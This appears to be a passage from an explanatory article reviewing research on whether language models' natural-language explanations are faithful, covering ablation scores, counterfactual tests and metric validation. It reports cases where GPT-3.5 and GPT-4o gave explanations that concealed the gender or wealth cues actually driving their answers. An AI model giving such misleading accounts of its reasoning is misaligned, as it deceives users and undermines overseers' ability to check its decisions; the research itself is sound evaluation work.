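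Models can do something similar without a template. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or traits in 85% of trials before the swap and 83% after it, but never mentioned gender. Hamming agreement counts joint omissions, so it would score the explanations as consistent on gender.

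Agreement across runs is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations agree more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful, and faithful ones agree 90% of the time. If the model makes up new unfaithful explanations in each run, they might agree only 30% of the time, and seeing agreement would raise the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 75%. If the unfaithful explanations are stock phrases that also agree 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly argues that a test supports a language model's account of a person's decision only if a system that merely invents plausible reasons would do worse on it.

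### When disagreement counts against an explanation

A low consistency score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are unfaithful either. E1 and E4 can both be partly faithful, and explanations written before the verdict can differ and all be accurate.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. An explanation has causal faithfulness if the verdict depends on its text, and explanatory faithfulness if the text describes what drove the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can have only the second kind.

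Contradictions between explanations of the same computation set an upper limit on how many can be faithful, but the absence of contradictions doesn't set a lower one. Suppose the model gives a one-word verdict before explaining it, and refuses the same file in all ten runs. Seven explanations cite too few credit accounts and three cite too many. The same computation produced all ten verdicts, so at least three explanations misreport it and at most 70% are faithful. Possibly none are, since the number of accounts may not have affected the refusal. For the same reason, all ten explanations could cite too few accounts and still be unfaithful.

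The same reasoning applies if one explanation gives the debt as the only reason and another gives the missed payments as the only reason, or if one cites the postcode and another rules it out. Differences in wording or in the choice of reasons don't set such a limit unless the explanations are presented as complete. Conflicts between two models' explanations don't set one either, because each model computes its own verdict.

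A false statement about an applicant's file doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful. If the applicant has two accounts and the model cites "too many", it may have misread the file in the same way when it computed the verdict. The explanation would then be faithful, because it reports the mistake that led to the verdict.

### Deleting the cited concepts

Bolla and colleagues measured consistency and a form of faithfulness in six models, using the same 150 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. To measure consistency, they ran every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Their Explanation Stability Index is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reasoning texts, over all 45 pairs of runs. They also calculated the mean Jaccard index of the cited factors and the share of runs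 that gave the same answer.

To measure faithfulness, they used ablation, which means removing something from the input to see whether the verdict changes. The model answers a question and cites up to five clinical concepts. The researchers then delete the mention of one concept from the question, ask again, and repeat this for each of the others. The Causal Faithfulness Score is

CFS = (number of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer) / (number of cited concepts).

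Their worked example uses the newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding, and cited the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and hypoparathyroidism. Deleting any one of the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, but deleting the facial features or the substance use did not, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60.

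Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are odd because they are conclusions the model drew, and neither is among the findings in the published case summary. Hypoparathyroidism is also another name for the answer the model chose. The model had to change its answer if the deletion removed that option, and the change was random if the deletion removed nothing.

Bolla and colleagues report that, over all models and questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. The six models' scores average 0.25, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table shows the results by model. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for answer consistency and for stability under paraphrasing.

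| Model | Similarity of reasoning | Factor overlap | CFS | Answer changes, same question (at least) | Answer changes, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
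| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Across the six models, those with more similar reasoning texts tended to have a lower CFS (rank correlation −0.81). Factor overlap, the other measure of consistency, had almost no correlation with CFS (−0.06), so the apparent relation between consistency and faithfulness depends on how one measures consistency. The correlation between the two consistency measures is only 0.35.

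With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these correlations is significant. The first depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1 and weakens to −0.67 without it. The paper also reports that model's similarity score as 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. The score is the lowest either way, so the ranking doesn't change, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat small differences in the table with caution.

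The paper's main correlation uses far more data. Over all 900 combinations of model and question, answer consistency correlated with CFS at −0.466, and the correlation was negative within each model, from −0.32 to −0.65. But answer consistency measures how often a model repeats its answer, not its explanation. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model which always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut and adding plausible reasons afterwards, but there are two simpler explanations.

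### Why unstable answers look faithful

The first is random variation. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 70% of runs. If it gave that answer the first time, asking the same question again will change the answer 30% of the time, so deleting concepts that have no influence would give a CFS of about 0.3. A change is even more likely if the first answer was an uncommon one. A perfectly stable model that cited the same irrelevant concepts would score 0. Unstable answers thus raise the score for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and this alone would produce a negative correlation.

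How much random changes in the answer matter depends on the temperature of the deletion runs. Bolla and colleagues state the temperature only for the ten-run test, which used 0.7, and they describe no control in which the model answers the unchanged question again. If the deletion runs also used 0.7, random changes would occur at a rate of at least one minus the answer consistency. That is how often a run departs from the most common answer, and two runs of the same question differ at least that often.

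For OpenBioLLM, this minimum is 0.27 and the CFS is 0.28, so nearly all of its apparent faithfulness could be noise. For MedGemma, the minimum is 0.04 and the CFS is 0.23. If we assume that deleting a concept that matters always changes the answer, we can correct for the minimum with (CFS − f)/(1 − f), where f is the rate of random changes. OpenBioLLM's score then falls to 0.01 and MedGemma's only to 0.20, so MedGemma now scores higher.

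A temperature of zero would remove most of the random changes, but any edit to the text can still tip a close decision. The paraphrase test gives an idea of how often this happens. Rewording a question without removing anything changed the answers of GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. (Rewording alters more of the text than a deletion, so the comparison is rough.)

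The same problem affects the comparison of right and wrong answers. CFS averaged 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, a difference that Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox". Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers would change more often whatever the researchers deleted. CFS was also higher on hard questions than on easy ones, as we would expect if hard questions have less stable answers.

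The second possible reason for a low score is redundant evidence. If a patient has four signs of a disease and one is deleted, a doctor would make the same diagnosis from the other three. A correct, well-supported answer therefore gets a low score even if the model used every sign it cited. Likewise, E1 would score 0/2 if either of its problems alone were enough for a refusal, as in the earlier example of removing one factor at a time.

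Redundancy could also explain why symptoms scored lowest among the concept types, since cases often list several symptoms that support the same answer. Deleting a cited symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical findings. Bolla and colleagues recommend treating explanations based on symptoms with caution, but they acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant cues in place and suggest deleting several concepts at once in future work.

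Random variation can't fully explain MedGemma's CFS of 0.900 on the questions where its answers were least consistent, because even random guessing among five options would give only 0.80. But MedGemma's overall consistency was so high that this group can contain at most about 20 questions. The study shows that a model can give stable answers with explanations whose concepts can each be removed without changing the answer, but it doesn't show that consistency makes an explanation less likely to be faithful.

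### Testing factors the explanation leaves out

Another gap in CFS is that it tests only the concepts an explanation cites. If debt and postcode are both necessary for a refusal, an explanation that cites only debt scores 1. Matton and colleagues test every concept in the question, cited or not, and compare its effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention it.

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question and suggests other values for them.
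2. It rewrites the question several times, each time removing or changing one concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, and the researchers compare its answers with those it gives to the original question.
4. The helper model checks how often the explanations present each concept as an influence.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the rates of mention.

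The effect of one edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

effect = Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y)/p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the edit.

Suppose the bank's model refuses the original file 90% of the time. Without the postcode it refuses 40% of the time, so the postcode's effect is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. Without the debt it refuses 80% of the time, so the debt's effect is 0.04. Removing the accounts makes no difference, so their effect is 0. If every explanation cites the debt and the accounts but never the postcode, the correlation between the effects (0.04, 0, 0.75) and the rates of mention (1, 1, 0) is almost −1, the lowest possible score. These explanations would still get the highest possible score on every measure of agreement between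 repeat samples.

One real example comes close to this. A rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as a third option. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Rate of mention |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
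| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had the largest effect. The plain correlation between how often the explanations cited a factor and how much that factor affected the answers is −0.50. The published score is −0.34 because the statistical model behind it also uses data from the other questions in the dataset.

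GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the helper model removed the mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model not to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hid this. Someone comparing repeated samples would see only the same sensible reason each time.

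The study scored three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets. Each range is a 90% credible interval, meaning the true score has a 90% probability of lying within it, given the statistical model.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

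The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little. The scores for single questions are even less certain. On the bake-sale question, each of the three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was no order of importance for its explanations to reflect. Claude still received a score of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

The method largely solves the problem of random variation by comparing distributions over 50 responses instead of single answers, but it doesn't fully solve redundancy. Matton and colleagues report that it can fail when concepts are correlated, and they too suggest changing several concepts at once.

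All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer biases of this kind. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that proprietary models reacted much less to demographic information in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for concept-based explanations, probably because of post-training. Hiring decisions like the nurse example may therefore be a poor test of current models' explanations, since an explanation that leaves out gender is accurate if gender had no effect.

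### How length distorts the comparison

Siegel and colleagues insert random adjectives and adverbs in the inserted-word test described earlier. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the model's explanation didn't mention the word.

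The original version of the test measures what share of the words that changed the verdict appear in the explanations. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation. Its explanations would also be identical across repeated samples, so it would score perfectly on both consistency and this test of faithfulness without showing the reader which words mattered.

Scoring the correlation between whether a word changes the verdict and whether the explanation mentions it prevents a model from scoring well by mentioning every word. But this correlation tends to favour short explanations. Suppose a researcher inserts 1,000 words, and 20 of them change the verdict. A model mentions 40% of those 20 words and 5% of the others when asked for concise explanations, and 85% and 40% when asked for comprehensive ones. The correlation is about 0.21 for the concise explanations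 and 0.13 for the comprehensive ones, although the comprehensive ones mention more of the words that changed the verdict.

| Style | Correlation if 20 of 1,000 words matter | Correlation if 500 of 1,000 matter |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensive | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The explanations are equally informative in both columns, but their order reverses because words that don't matter far outnumber words that do in the first column. Mentioning words that don't matter therefore lowers the score more than leaving out words that do. The real tests resemble the first column. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and concise explanations scored higher.

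Siegel and colleagues propose a score called F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many of the inserted words matter. They ask for explanations of different lengths and plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant words mentioned. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two styles in the example give a combined score of 0.78.

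Length also affects consistency scores. An explanation that cites only the main factor is easier to repeat, as we saw with the Jaccard index, and it can get a CFS of 1 where a fuller explanation would get 1/5. If researchers compare prompts that produce explanations of different lengths, consistency and faithfulness may seem to rise together only because brevity raises both scores. Comparing explanations of similar length would avoid this.

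The study covered 75 models, including a few proprietary ones, and the open models had up to 72 billion parameters. Faithfulness rose with task accuracy and, within each family, with model size. This seems to conflict with the correctness paradox, but differences between the tests could explain it. Siegel and colleagues used a temperature of zero so that verdicts would not change at random, and they added words instead of deleting evidence that the rest of the text might also supply. They also used everyday language tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are likely to be the plausible ones. They warn that the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

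### Explanations whose faithfulness is known

The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as the AI company Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog, so researchers can't simply check a metric against them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this by changing what a model treats as true. They give one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

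A good metric should give the faithful explanation in each pair a higher score. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs for which it does so, and random scores would give 0.5. An edit is usually a statement added to the prompt, and the researchers write the explanations themselves so that each one clearly reflects an edit.

A measure of agreement between repeat samples would give both copies a score of 1 on this test if the first answered "researcher" in all ten runs and the second answered "lawyer" in all ten. Any score based only on the texts also stays the same when we swap the two copies, but the swap reverses which explanation is faithful. We can therefore tell without running the test that the measure's diagnosticity over both directions must be exactly 0.5.

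Metrics that also use the model's behaviour can do better, but often not by much. The table shows results from the first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
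| Simulation by another model | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserted words | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes to the reasoning | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
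| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, and five of its eight results were significantly better than chance. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the verdict and to the explanation, was the best of the three metrics for explanations written after the answer. For reasoning written before the answer, it had the highest average, about 0.56, but that average would be 0.51 without one result of 0.94.

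That result comes from the least trustworthy task. In a typical question, the model must supply the missing word in "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One copy of the model keeps Paris as the capital of France, while the other is given a different capital but still treats Paris as a French city. Either relation leads to "France", so these explanations also show that two different reasons can each be enough for an answer.

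To check that the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each copy assigned a higher probability to the explanation meant to be faithful than to the other one. On the analogies it did so less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. Some explanations labelled faithful may therefore have been unfaithful, so Gemma's 0.94 and Qwen's 0.32 are weak evidence about CC-SHAP.

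The scores near zero come instead from ties. Simulation and the inserted-word test give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie, and the first version counted every tie as a failure. A metric that is right on 1% of pairs, wrong on 1% and tied on the rest scores 0.01 under that rule, but 0.50 if a tie counts as half. The published version counts ties as half and leaves out the inserted-word test.

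The conclusions also changed. The first version stated that all the metrics often fail to beat chance. The published version reports that performance varies with the task and the model, and that the "filler tokens" metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, works best overall. That metric averages 0.49 in the first version's table. Zaman and Srivastava also note that the results depend heavily on whether the scoring treats a rise in the model's confidence after the reasoning is corrupted the same as a fall. Because the rankings are this sensitive, a correlation between consistency and any one of these metrics would be weak evidence about faithfulness.

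The researchers wrote short explanations for the tests, and these are simpler than most real ones. The metrics generally did worse in an experiment with explanations generated by Qwen2.5-7B, partly because those explanations often didn't mention the edited fact. Using larger Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, didn't consistently improve the four metrics that the researchers tried on them.

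Zaman and Srivastava (2026) also question the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer, and recommend using several kinds of test. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) instead look inside the model with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They argue that this avoids the unnatural inputs that deletions and insertions can create. But it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of proprietary models rarely give.

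Mayne and colleagues included newer models in their simulation study but collected only one output per input, so the study can't show whether the explanations a model repeats are more informative than those it gives only once.
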